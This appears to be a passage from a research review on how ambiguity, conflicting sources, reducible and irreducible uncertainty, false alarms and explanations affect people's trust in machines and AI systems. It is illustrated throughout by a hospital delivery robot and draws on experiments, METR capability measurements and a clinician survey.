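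Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, tested how people respond when experts are unsure or disagree. In their first study, 470 adults imagined that they ran a gallery with room for one of two collections of 20 artworks, some of which might be fake. A pair of experts had examined each collection. Some pairs agreed on every work, some were unsure about several works, and some disagreed about several. Participants estimated how many works were genuine and chose which experts to hire in future. Sometimes they saw only the totals, and sometimes both experts' verdicts on each work.

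| Preference | Totals only | Verdict on each work |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who reached clear, shared verdicts over unsure experts | 84% | 85% |
| Experts who reached clear, shared verdicts over disagreeing experts | 82% | 82% |
| Unsure experts over disagreeing experts | 65% | 57% |

Seeing the individual works did not remove either aversion, and it made people much more pessimistic. The share of estimates for unsure experts at the bottom of the possible range rose from 30 per cent when people saw only the totals to 49 per cent when they saw the verdicts on each work, while the share at the midpoint fell from 30 to 13 per cent. Estimates for disagreeing experts followed the same pattern. Very few people ignored the unclear works, so most would probably not ignore the robot's missing arrival times either.

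Pessimism explained only part of the preference, which remained after Smithson and colleagues accounted for the estimates. The rest may partly reflect a judgement of competence. An expert who cannot decide about eight of 20 paintings may know less than one who can, so people could prefer the second without disliking ambiguity. The choices were also hypothetical and did not affect anyone's pay.

Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, paid people for their choices while scanning their brains. On each trial, participants could take a sure $3 or try to win $10 by guessing which of three types of card they would draw from a deck of 100. They always knew the number of cards of the first type. For the other two types, they learned the exact numbers, only the combined total (ambiguity), or two contradictory sets of numbers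 (conflict). In 32 trials of each kind, the 32 people in the analysis bet on these two types an average of 5.4 times with exact numbers, 8.6 times with ambiguity and 4.4 times with conflict.

These participants therefore sought ambiguity and avoided conflict. Their average chance of winning an ambiguous or conflicting bet was between 3 and 47 per cent, and having so many long shots could explain why they liked ambiguity. Pushkarskaya and colleagues add that the ambiguous bets may have looked attractive next to the conflicting ones. Hopeful participants also had a reason to prefer ambiguity because of how the trials were designed. In one ambiguous trial, there were six cards of two types, so up to six could have been the type a participant chose. In the matching conflict trial, the sources said two or four, so the average was still three, but the most a participant could hope for was four.

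The scans linked the two kinds of uncertainty to different brain regions. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex fell as ambiguity increased, while activity in the left ventral striatum rose as conflict increased. The correlation between participants' attitudes to ambiguity and conflict was .29, which was not statistically significant. But Pushkarskaya and colleagues calculated this from only 30 people, after removing outliers, so the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to fairly strong. The scans support the claim that people process the two displays differently more strongly than the claim that ambiguity and conflict are different kinds of uncertainty.

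### Doubt about the sources

The two pairs of battery sensors give the nurse the same range for the battery's charge but different evidence about the sensors themselves. Two sensors that both read 20 to 80 per cent may both be right. If one reads exactly 20 and the other exactly 80, at least one is wrong, and she doesn't know which. She can reasonably trust the disagreeing pair less, even if her estimate of the charge stays at 50 per cent.

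*Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general account, arguing that conflicting information creates uncertainty about the world, as ambiguity does, and also doubt about the sources' honesty or competence. In the first experiment, 100 people read about a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones. For half of the participants, two bloggers both put the chance of a good result between 30 and 70 per cent. For the others, one blogger put it at 30 per cent and the other at 70.

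Participants rated the credibility of the vague bloggers at 41 out of 100 on average, and that of the disagreeing bloggers at 24. Zhu and colleagues also measured what known probability participants found as attractive as the uncertain option. Someone who took the midpoint and did not mind the uncertainty would answer 50 per cent. The average answer was 45 per cent for vague bloggers and 38 per cent for disagreeing ones, so disagreement more than doubled the discount, from 5 points to 12. Lower credibility statistically accounted for about a third of the difference.

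A second experiment, with 195 people, used only the medicine and described some sources as doctors or politicians. Participants found doctors more credible than politicians and valued the medicine more when doctors vouched for it. Conflict still reduced credibility in every group, but 36 per cent of participants found the disagreeing sources at least as credible as the vague ones. These participants tended to be somewhat more trusting in general.

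In the third experiment, 240 people first saw vague sources with no stated occupation, then disagreeing ones. Half of them judged the disagreeing sources before learning that those sources were doctors. The disagreeing sources' credibility ratings then rose from 39 to 55, about the same as for the vague sources. The gap in preference also shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Learning the occupation helped less for the other half, who learned it at the same time as the disagreement.

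Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that lost credibility causes conflict aversion. The comparison is uneven, though, because it sets doctors who disagree against strangers who are vague. In the second experiment, where some participants judged both vague and disagreeing doctors, the vague doctors still scored higher on credibility (62 to 51) and preference (46 to 41 per cent). The results show that a source's good standing can make up for disagreement, but not that it removes people's aversion to it.

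It is also unclear which part of credibility matters, because Zhu and colleagues did not measure honesty and expertise separately, and calling someone a doctor could raise both. People may suspect that one of two disagreeing bloggers is being paid to promote the medicine. When two battery sensors disagree, the nurse is more likely to suspect that one is broken, which an engineer could check.

### Machines that disagree

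Smithson predicted that a machine whose signals conflict will lose more trust than one whose signals are vague but agree, and that the same will be true of several machines working together. He also expected disagreement among machines to make their human teammates more cautious.

In the closest test, the second study by Smithson and colleagues, 556 people chose between weather-forecasting companies. Participants collected 12 forecasts from each of two companies. One type of company always predicted rain or sun, another sometimes said it could not give a clear forecast, and a third sometimes said its models disagreed. The estimated odds of preferring a vague company to one with disagreeing models were 4.4 to 1.

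Participants then saw the actual weather. The vague and disagreeing companies had issued the same numbers of definite forecasts, with the same results, but the odds of preferring the vague company were now 6.5 to 1, and the odds of judging it more accurate were 6.8 to 1. This supports Smithson's prediction and suggests that a track record may not repair the harm that disagreement does. However, participants were choosing between imaginary companies and did not have to decide whether to act on a forecast, and nobody measured their trust in the models themselves.

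Recent experiments on AI advice are closer to real use but do not make the comparison needed to test the prediction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI system showed separate pieces of advice based on different kinds of data. Its accuracy was 75 per cent whether or not these agreed, yet participants found agreement reassuring. Their reassurance was mistaken in this experiment, but it would be sensible with a system whose parts disagree mainly when it is wrong. Participants never learned whether the advice was correct, so they could not discover that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. The experiment compared agreement with disagreement but did not test cases in which the parts agreed on a vague answer.

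*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from several AI systems and counted them as relying on that advice if they followed the majority. This measure suits a study of whether people conform to a group of machines, but it could miss a loss of trust. A person who reluctantly follows three systems against two would count the same as one who happily follows five that agree. The measure also doesn't work when two systems disagree, because there is no majority to follow.

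A language model can also contradict itself, for instance by answering the same question differently on different days. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI advice can sway people's moral judgements even when it is inconsistent. This evidence does not necessarily count against Smithson's prediction, which applies only to people who notice the contradiction. A user who asks once sees one confident answer and no sign of conflict. An experimenter could test the prediction by showing one group two contradictory answers from the same model and another group two identical answers that leave the question open.

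The experimenter would also need to measure reliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated one bad assistant's reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but still followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. Contradictory answers could similarly lower people's opinion of a model without much reducing their use of it.

Smithson suggests making a robot's failure indicators so sensitive that at least one is likely to light up even when a fault is improbable, because in his view conflicting indicators make a human overseer more cautious. But such sensitivity also produces false alarms. If a robot has two independent indicators that each give a false alarm on 10 per cent of fault-free trips, exactly one will light up on 18 per cent of those trips. An overseer who sees them disagree that often may stop trusting them long before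 a real fault occurs.

### Whether conflict is only a form of ambiguity

Some theories of imprecise probability represent uncertainty as a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and don't need a separate category for conflict. If the set covers everything between the lowest and highest estimates, both pairs of battery sensors produce the same set, from 0.2 to 0.8. A person who considers only the worst case will use 0.2 for both pairs, and one who weights the worst and best cases equally will use 0.5 for both. Any rule that depends only on the ends of the range implies that people should be indifferent between the pairs.

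Other ways of combining sources do distinguish conflict from ambiguity. If the nurse averages the two sensors' estimates, 20 and 80 per cent become exactly 50 per cent, while two ranges of 20 to 80 per cent remain a range. By that method, somebody who dislikes vague odds should prefer the sensors that disagree, but most people prefer the ones that agree. Gajdos and Vergnaud therefore proposed a model in which people can have different attitudes to ambiguity and conflict. Smithson tested five models, including a version of this one, against people's judgements of forecasts, and none passed every test. People who thought a pair of forecasts was vaguer also tended to think that the forecasts conflicted more.

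*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* provides the best evidence for treating conflict as ambiguity. When participants chose between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one, their choices did not depend on whether the uncertainty was ambiguous or conflicting. When they chose directly between an ambiguous lottery and an otherwise identical conflicting one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflict. A poster by Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, describes a similar design, with a certain $5 against prizes of up to $120 and matched odds such as 25 and 75 per cent. The proposed explanation is that people treat conflict as ambiguity when they see it alone, and as something worse only when they can compare the two.

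The gallery study fits this explanation, since people avoided unsure experts and disagreeing experts about equally when the alternative was experts who were sure. Other results do not fit it. In the first experiment by Zhu and colleagues, each participant saw either only vague bloggers or only disagreeing ones, and those who saw disagreement valued the options less. In the weather study, different people made each comparison, and the odds of preferring a company with clear forecasts were 3.6 to 1 when the alternative was a vague company but 6.7 to 1 when it was a company whose models disagreed.

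This difference might arise partly because people can doubt some sources. Participants have little reason to wonder who is wrong when a lottery has two stated probabilities, but more reason when a blogger or a forecasting company makes the prediction. The gallery study is an exception, because its experts could also be wrong. No experiment has yet varied the sources and the comparison together.

The theories that merge vagueness and disagreement may be adequate when the nurse only has to decide whether the battery will last tonight, but they leave out what she can learn about the sensors from a disagreement. If both sensors give a range of 20 to 80 per cent, a better sensor might narrow it. If one gives 20 per cent and the other gives 80, she should first ask someone to find out which is faulty.

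## Uncertainty that can be reduced, uncertainty that cannot, and unknown outcomes

The nurse's doubt about the battery is reducible because an engineer can find out which of the two sensors is faulty when their readings differ. But her doubt about whether a patient will faint in the corridor and block the robot is irreducible. Smithson suggested that reducible doubts may damage trust less than irreducible ones. Researchers have since studied both kinds of doubt about machines but have rarely tested his idea.

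### What more information could change

Suppose the robot gets stuck in the new wing because a fire door opens towards it, and its software assumes that all doors open the other way. Beforehand, the nurse might have put the chance of failure at 50 per cent, but the door was always going to stop the robot. One trial run would have made her nearly certain that it would fail. Now suppose the robot is late because a patient faints in front of it. The hospital might know from its records that this happens on one night in a thousand. More years of records would make that figure more exact, but staff still couldn't predict which night it would happen.

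Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what people can still learn before they have to decide. At nine o'clock, nobody can know whether there will be a queue for the lift at ten, so a nurse planning her evening cannot reduce that uncertainty. At five to ten, a camera outside the lift could show the queue, and the robot could take another lift. It also depends on who is uncertain, since an engineer can read the robot's software to find out what it assumes about doors and the nurse cannot.

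Someone who thinks every event has a complete physical cause could call all uncertainty reducible in principle, even uncertainty about the patient who faints. That would make the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty useless to the nurse, who needs to know what she could realistically find out.

Smithson expected irreducible uncertainty about machines to become more common as AI grows more complex. But complexity alone doesn't make a program random. A program that nobody fully understands may still do the same thing every time in the same situation, and testers can learn what it does by running it. His prediction makes more sense if "irreducible" includes uncertainty that people could remove in theory but lack the time or skill to.

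### Dividing a model's uncertainty in two

Engineers can estimate how much of a program's uncertainty is of each kind. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that common methods produce several predictions for the same case. Suppose the hospital wants software to predict whether a delivery will be late. It could train several models on the same delivery records, each starting from different random settings, and compare their predictions.

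The comparison uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If a model gives lateness a probability of p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. With more than two outcomes, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and it divides into two parts:

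total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

Expected entropy is the average of the models' separate entropies. It estimates the irreducible part of the uncertainty and is high when each model's prediction is uncertain. Mutual information estimates the reducible part. It measures how much the uncertainty would fall, on average, if the correct model were known, so it is high when the models' predictions differ. The table shows the results for two models.

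| Models' probabilities of lateness | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

A nurse shown only the average would see 50 per cent in three of these four cases. If both models give 0.5, more records of the same sort will probably not help her. If they give 0.9 and 0.1, at least one is far from the true rate for such deliveries, and more records could show which.

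Both estimates can mislead. If the hospital's records contain no night deliveries, all the models may make the same mistake about tonight. The mutual information would then be near zero because the models agree, even though nobody knows how the robot performs at night. The expected entropy is irreducible only as long as the models' inputs stay the same. If the hospital gave the models pictures from a camera outside the lift, some of that uncertainty would disappear.

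### Too few long tasks

People who test AI systems face reducible uncertainty when they have too few suitable tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a "50 per cent time horizon" for many models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates success to task length.

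In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its estimates of the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Tasks that a model almost always completes do little to show where its success rate falls to half, so METR needs tasks near that length, but it had few. In METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

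Adding tasks had already narrowed the interval for another model, Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The interval's upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, or from about 21 hours to about 12, although the model was the same. The intervals still leave out some reducible uncertainty. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs, which would not reveal a consistent error in the estimates of how long tasks take people.

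Even a perfectly measured time horizon would leave a user with both reducible and irreducible uncertainty about a particular job. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks are treated as even chances, the total entropy is 1 bit when the task is unidentified, and the expected entropy is a third of a bit once it is known. Identifying the task would therefore remove two thirds of the uncertainty on average. That figure is probably slightly too high, because METR usually makes only six runs per task, and a model with a 90 per cent chance of success would complete all six more than half the time and appear perfectly reliable.

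### Whether reducible doubts do less harm

Smithson thought that reducible unknowns might damage trust less than irreducible ones, especially if someone is working to eliminate them. He cited no experiment, but there is a good practical reason to prefer reducible unknowns.

Suppose two robots each have a 50 per cent chance of reaching a hospital annex on time. The first is late at random on half its trips. The second is either always on time or always late, depending on whether it fits through the annex door, which nobody has measured. Both carry pillowcases. An on-time delivery saves the staff a walk, and a late one is as bad as a saved walk is good. The first robot is worth nothing on average, however often the hospital uses it. The second is also worth nothing on average on its first trip, but the staff learn from that trip whether it fits. If it does, each of the next nine trips saves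 a walk, and if it doesn't, they stop sending it. If there are ten deliveries to make, the second robot is therefore worth 4.5 saved walks on average.

This advantage depends on being able to learn before much harm is done. If the robot is carrying an antibiotic, a trial trip could cause a patient to miss a dose, so it would be better to measure the door. If the nurse needs only one delivery and has no time to measure anything, she has no practical reason to prefer either robot.

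She might even trust the second robot less, because someone should have measured the door, whereas nobody is to blame when a patient faints. A manufacturer that neglected this may have neglected other things. Smithson's condition that someone is working on the problem partly answers this objection. A nurse who hears that an engineer is coming tomorrow may forgive the oversight, but probably not if she has heard the same promise for a year.

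### Forecasts of unpredictable events

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports the most often cited experiments on this question. Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict.

In some of the studies, participants forecast outcomes that varied in predictability, and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* gives the example of random outcomes versus outcomes fixed by an equation. The algorithm always used the best available strategy, so its forecasts got worse only because the outcomes became harder to predict. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants still chose their own forecasts more often as uncertainty rose, even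 when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

Dietvorst and Bharti explain this by "diminishing sensitivity" to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between being off by ten and by twelve. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by 4, while a person's are exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half. The algorithm has the smaller average error, 4 against 4.5. But if displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the average displeasure is 2 with the algorithm and 1.5 with the person, so people would choose the person. When a task is predictable, a good algorithm is nearly always close to perfect, so there is no reason to choose a more variable forecaster. As the task becomes less predictable, people start to prefer a forecaster who might get it exactly right.

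*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies that fit this explanation. For example, participants tended to predict the most likely outcome. If a number generator produces 5 most often but averages 3.2, guessing 5 gives the best chance of being exactly right, while guessing 3.2 minimises the average squared error.

However, the representative survey in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in the errors that people would accept from algorithms. Both results could be right, because the survey was about how many errors people accept, while Dietvorst and Bharti were interested in how far a forecast misses. A rival explanation is that people ask only whether an algorithm meets a fixed goal. They would then reject more algorithms as a task becomes less predictable, whatever they feel about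 large and small errors. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, participants kept to human forecasts although they expected the algorithm to do better, because they had heard that it usually fell short of their performance goal.

Whichever explanation is right, the experiments support half of Smithson's conjecture, that irreducible uncertainty makes people less willing to rely on a machine. They don't show that reducible uncertainty has a smaller effect, because Dietvorst and Bharti varied the amount of uncertainty, not whether it could be reduced. If people care only about the chance of a near-perfect answer, an algorithm that errs because it has seen too few examples should deter them as much as one that errs equally often because the outcome is random. The participants also chose between the algorithm and themselves, so their choices depended partly on how well they expected to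 perform. These choices measure reliance more than trust.

Dietvorst has suggested a way in which reducibility could matter. People may think a learning algorithm is more likely than a fixed one to perform almost perfectly, even if both have the same record, because they expect it to improve. He had not tested this, according to Chicago Booth. An experiment could show everyone the same past errors, tell one group that the algorithm needs more data and the other that the outcomes are partly random, and then let both groups choose whether to use it. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* also leaves to future experiments the question of whether people accept more errors from algorithms as epistemic uncertainty grows.

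### What clinicians want from an unsure system

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of uncertainty directly in *The Clinician's Veto*. They surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs, most of them from one university hospital system. The clinicians imagined an AI system that prescribes by itself but refers a case to them when its confidence is low. In one scenario, its confidence was low because several drugs were medically defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour one, which the researchers class as irreducible uncertainty. In the other, its confidence was low because its training data contained few similar patients, which they class as reducible. The clinicians saw the descriptions but not the technical names.

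Of the clinicians, 59.8 per cent said the two cases required fundamentally different approaches to the review, 9.8 per cent saw minor differences, 22.7 per cent would review both in the same way, and 7.6 per cent were unsure. The clinicians also chose what the system should show them.

| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs (irreducible) | Rare type of patient (reducible) |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
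| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Clinicians who ask for only the clinical data are asking the system to abstain from giving advice. LaRocco and colleagues favour abstention for rare types of patient because the system has no sound basis for a recommendation, and clinicians tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Just under half of the clinicians wanted the system to abstain.

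The result seems to count against Smithson, since clinicians wanted less advice when the uncertainty was reducible. But reducing it would require data on hundreds of similar patients, and the patient needs a prescription today. Uncertainty about which of several defensible drugs to prescribe may be irreducible only until somebody runs a trial that compares them. A clinician may also trust a system more because it gives no advice when it has too little information. LaRocco and colleagues did not measure trust, so their survey cannot show whether a wish for abstention reflects high or low trust.

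These are also stated preferences about imaginary cases. A clinician who asks for only the clinical data in a survey might want a suggestion at the end of a long shift, and the survey did not observe what clinicians would prescribe. The scenario's mention of several defensible drugs may also have prompted clinicians to ask for a list of them. Most of the clinicians did not want such a system. More than 83 per cent opposed letting AI issue new prescriptions without a clinician's approval, and 67.4 per cent would not permit AI prescribing without a mechanism that refers low-confidence cases to a clinician.

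LaRocco and colleagues argue that responsibility for a bad outcome should also depend on the kind of uncertainty. It rests more naturally with the clinician if several drugs were defensible and the clinician chose one, and with the developer if the system had data on too few similar patients, much like blaming the manufacturer for the unmeasured door. The survey asked clinicians to assign responsibility for a bad drug reaction, but the cases differed in how confident the system was and whether it had referred the case, so the answers do not show whether clinicians would divide responsibility this way.

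Many displays don't give users the information to make such distinctions. Rollwagen and colleagues tested scheduling software with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The software forecast the need for care and staff absences over the next 30 days. One version added a 95 per cent range that combined both kinds of uncertainty. Participants' confidence in their decisions averaged 5.00 out of 7 without the range and 3.94 with it. Many misread the range, thinking the most uncertain day was the one where it peaked rather than the one where it was widest.

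One participant wondered why the software could calculate absences exactly on some days but not on others. The reason would affect what a planner should do. If the software has few records of absences during school holidays, the planner could ask a colleague who remembers last year. If the records are good but illness is unpredictable, the planner needs a spare nurse. A single range cannot distinguish these cases, so the study shows only that displaying uncertainty can lower confidence, not whether the kind of uncertainty matters.

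### Outcomes that nobody has listed

With sample-space ignorance, the nurse knows neither all the possible outcomes nor their probabilities. A player drawing from Ellsberg's second urn at least knows that every ball is red or black, but complex software is more like a bag that might contain balls of any colour.

An incomplete list of outcomes undermines the nurse's calculations. She cannot start by giving each of K outcomes a probability of 1/K if she doesn't know K. Entropy also covers only the outcomes on the list. If two models predict only whether a delivery will be late, and both assign a probability close to 1 to it being on time, the total entropy will be close to zero even though the robot could bring another patient's drugs.

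Records can give some idea of how incomplete a list is. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed how to use the number of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance of meeting something new. Suppose 100 of the robot's last 1,000 deliveries failed. Busy lifts caused 60 of the failures, blocked corridors caused 30, and the other ten each had a cause that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next delivery will fail in a new way is 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. If every cause had occurred many times, the estimate would be close to zero.

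The estimate assumes that future deliveries will resemble past ones, which may not hold after a software update or the addition of a new wing. It also does not indicate how bad the new failure would be. The nurse's threshold for relying on the robot depends on L, the harm from a failure, and she cannot estimate L for a harm that nobody has imagined.

People seem to dislike this kind of ignorance, and Smithson cites a study he carried out with Bartos and Takemura that found this. In 2018 he knew of no work on how it affects trust, but thought that people would trust a machine more if they believed that all its possible failures were known. Direct tests of this still seem to be missing. The closest evidence here is the clinicians' answers about a rare type of patient, but these concern unfamiliar conditions more than unknown outcomes. For example, a system that has seen few such patients may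 choose badly among familiar drugs whose side effects doctors already know.

A test would have to account for the length of the list. A manufacturer that lists every known failure may reassure the nurse that little is missing, but a longer list may also make failure seem more likely, as it does when people start by assuming that each outcome is equally likely. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving two groups the same list of ten failures, then telling one group that the list is complete and the other that engineers expect to find more. Both groups should also see the same overall failure rate, because otherwise the second group could reasonably conclude that its robot fails more often.

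Familiarity might weaken any effect. People react most strongly to risks that are hard to understand, involuntary and invisible, such as those of nuclear power, and tend to be complacent about familiar, voluntary ones, such as driving. An unknown fault in a new robot is invisible and hard to understand. But after two years of punctual deliveries, the nurse may have stopped worrying about such faults, even if several software updates have introduced some that nobody has found.

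The nurse can't plan separately for a failure nobody has thought of, but she can avoid decisions she couldn't reverse. Smithson and Ben-Haim argue that choices people can steer or reverse hold up better under extreme uncertainty, and Smithson thinks they also threaten trust less. Keeping an emergency dose on the ward would protect the patient if the robot got stuck, lost power or failed to arrive for an unforeseen reason. It would not help if the robot brought the wrong drug and the nurse gave it, so she would still need to read the label.

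## Uncertainty about the machine's performance and one's own

A nurse deciding whether to depend on the robot has to compare its performance with her own. She is uncertain about both and can misjudge either. If she reads the label before giving a drug, she will catch the robot's mistakes only if she makes fewer herself. How much her doubts about the robot matter depends on what it is allowed to do, how it errs, whether anyone explains its errors and whether she can undo them.

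### What the machine does on its own

Smithson expected doubts about a machine to matter more as people gave it more to do and more control over important decisions. A robot that only carries a locked drawer can arrive late or go to the wrong ward. If the hospital also let the robot replace an out-of-stock antibiotic with a similar one, a software fault could give the patient a drug they are allergic to. Even if the nurse thought faults were no more likely than before, she would have more to lose from one, so the chance of a fault would have to be lower before she relied on the robot.

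Yagoda and Gillan separate a machine's intelligence from its autonomy. An expert system that recommends drugs to a doctor has high intelligence and little autonomy, while a battery works without supervision but has no intelligence. Smithson thought that uncertainty would affect trust more if either was high. The battery is an awkward example for this view, because doubts about a battery matter little in a wall clock and a great deal in a pacemaker. The effect of uncertainty seems to depend more on what relies on the machine than on how independently it works.

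There is little direct evidence about autonomy. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) concludes from earlier work that errors reduce trust in a machine less at lower levels of automation. But in that work, the systems in which people lost less trust also explained their decisions, and the explanations may account for the smaller loss. The paper also describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen with 122 people, whose trust in driving automation fell after a malfunction and after a request to take over.

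A machine can also raise trust by asking for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot could try to pick up an object alone or ask the supervisor to steer its arm. Their estimates suggest that asking could increase trust when obstacles were in the way. A supervisor who can see the obstacle understands the request, whereas a driver may not know why a car has handed back control.

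### False alarms and misses

Suppose the robot's drawer has a sensor that sounds an alarm if the antibiotic gets too warm. The sensor can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when the drug is spoiled (a miss). Following Meyer, researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and relaxing when there is none "reliance". Both are reliance in the wider sense of depending on a machine, so "acting" and "relaxing" are clearer terms.

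False alarms should make the nurse slower to act, because an alarm is then weaker evidence of a problem. If the monitor misses problems, she should be less willing to relax when it is silent, since silence is weaker evidence that all is well. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people respond this selectively. They gave 32 students a joystick task and a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which it did on half the trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 48 of 80 trials, one prone to false alarms and the other prone to misses.

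| | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, alarm sounds | 40 | 8 |
| Failure, alarm silent | 0 | 32 |
| No failure, alarm sounds | 32 | 0 |
| No failure, alarm silent | 8 | 40 |
| Chance of a failure after an alarm | 40/72 = 56% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Chance of a failure during silence | 0/8 = 0% | 32/72 = 44% |

Both alarms are 60 per cent reliable, but a student should respond to them in opposite ways. Before hearing anything, the student should put the chance of a failure at 50 per cent. An alarm from the system prone to false alarms raises this only to 56 per cent, so the student should check the gauge. Silence from this system means there is no failure, so the student can ignore the gauge until the alarm sounds. With the system prone to misses, the student should act on every alarm immediately but keep watching the gauge between alarms.

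The students had been told which kind of error to expect, and those with the miss-prone alarm behaved much as they should. They responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as quickly as the group with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). They also noticed 95 per cent of the failures that the alarm missed. But watching the gauge distracted them from the joystick, and their average error on it was 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alarm or none.

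False alarms did wider damage, making students rely less on the system's silence as well as its alarms. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, apparently because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35 per cent of the false ones. They also did badly at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, with an average error of 243, although silence from this system always meant that the gauge was fine. They were even worse than students with no alarm at telling failures from normal readings.

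Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. The extra noise may have broken the students' concentration. Students may have looked at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alarm faster. Or students may have come to see the whole system as bad, without distinguishing between its errors, because false alarms are obvious and annoying. Only the last explanation is about trust, and the experiment measured behaviour, so it cannot show that lost trust was responsible. Each group had only about eight students.

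False alarms are not always worse than misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most studies used difficult detection tasks, in which people may not notice a miss. When Madhavan and colleagues compared misses and false alarms that were easy to spot, the two had similar effects on trust. A miss can also have more serious consequences, since a train that fails to detect a person may kill them, while one that brakes for a cardboard box arrives late. In a fault-detection task, when an AI system missed a fault and highlighted a healthy area in the same case, the harm was greater than the sum of the harm from each error alone.

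How often failures happen also matters. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), some participants used an aid that was right on 62 of 100 trials. Only ten trials contained something to detect, and the aid caught eight of them while giving 36 false alarms. The aid was therefore correct 18 per cent of the time when it gave an alarm (8 in 44) and 96 per cent when it stayed silent (54 in 56).

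Researchers can measure how much an alarm influences people without asking them about trust. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a method that compares how much evidence a person needs before acting when an alarm has sounded and when it has not. For example, a nurse might throw away an antibiotic that feels slightly warm if the alarm has sounded, but otherwise only if it feels hot. The larger the difference, the more weight she gives the alarm. Researchers can also calculate the best difference for a given alarm and use it to judge whether she gives the alarm too much weight or too little.

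### Explanations for errors

Dzindolet and colleagues found that people distrusted even a generally good automated aid until they learned why it made errors. Explanations could also maintain or increase trust when the aid performed poorly. Smithson added the condition that the explanation must not suggest incompetence or betrayal. A nurse might forgive a robot's late delivery if she hears that a bed was blocking the lift, but not if she hears that the robot confuses wards 6 and 9.

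An explanation helps her decide well only if it helps her predict the next error. Once she knows the robot confuses those two wards, she can trust it with deliveries to ward 4 and check the others. Hearing that "all robots make the occasional mistake" might make her more forgiving, but it wouldn't help her identify bad deliveries.

Later research on AI advice suggests that many explanations are unhelpful in this way. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which explanations gave people more confidence in an AI system and led them to accept more of its correct recommendations, but did not help them reject wrong ones. Explanations can also influence people who have other evidence. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues simulated an emergency in which a guide robot sent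 people in a different direction from the crowd. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions, which helps them only if the robot's route is better than the crowd's.

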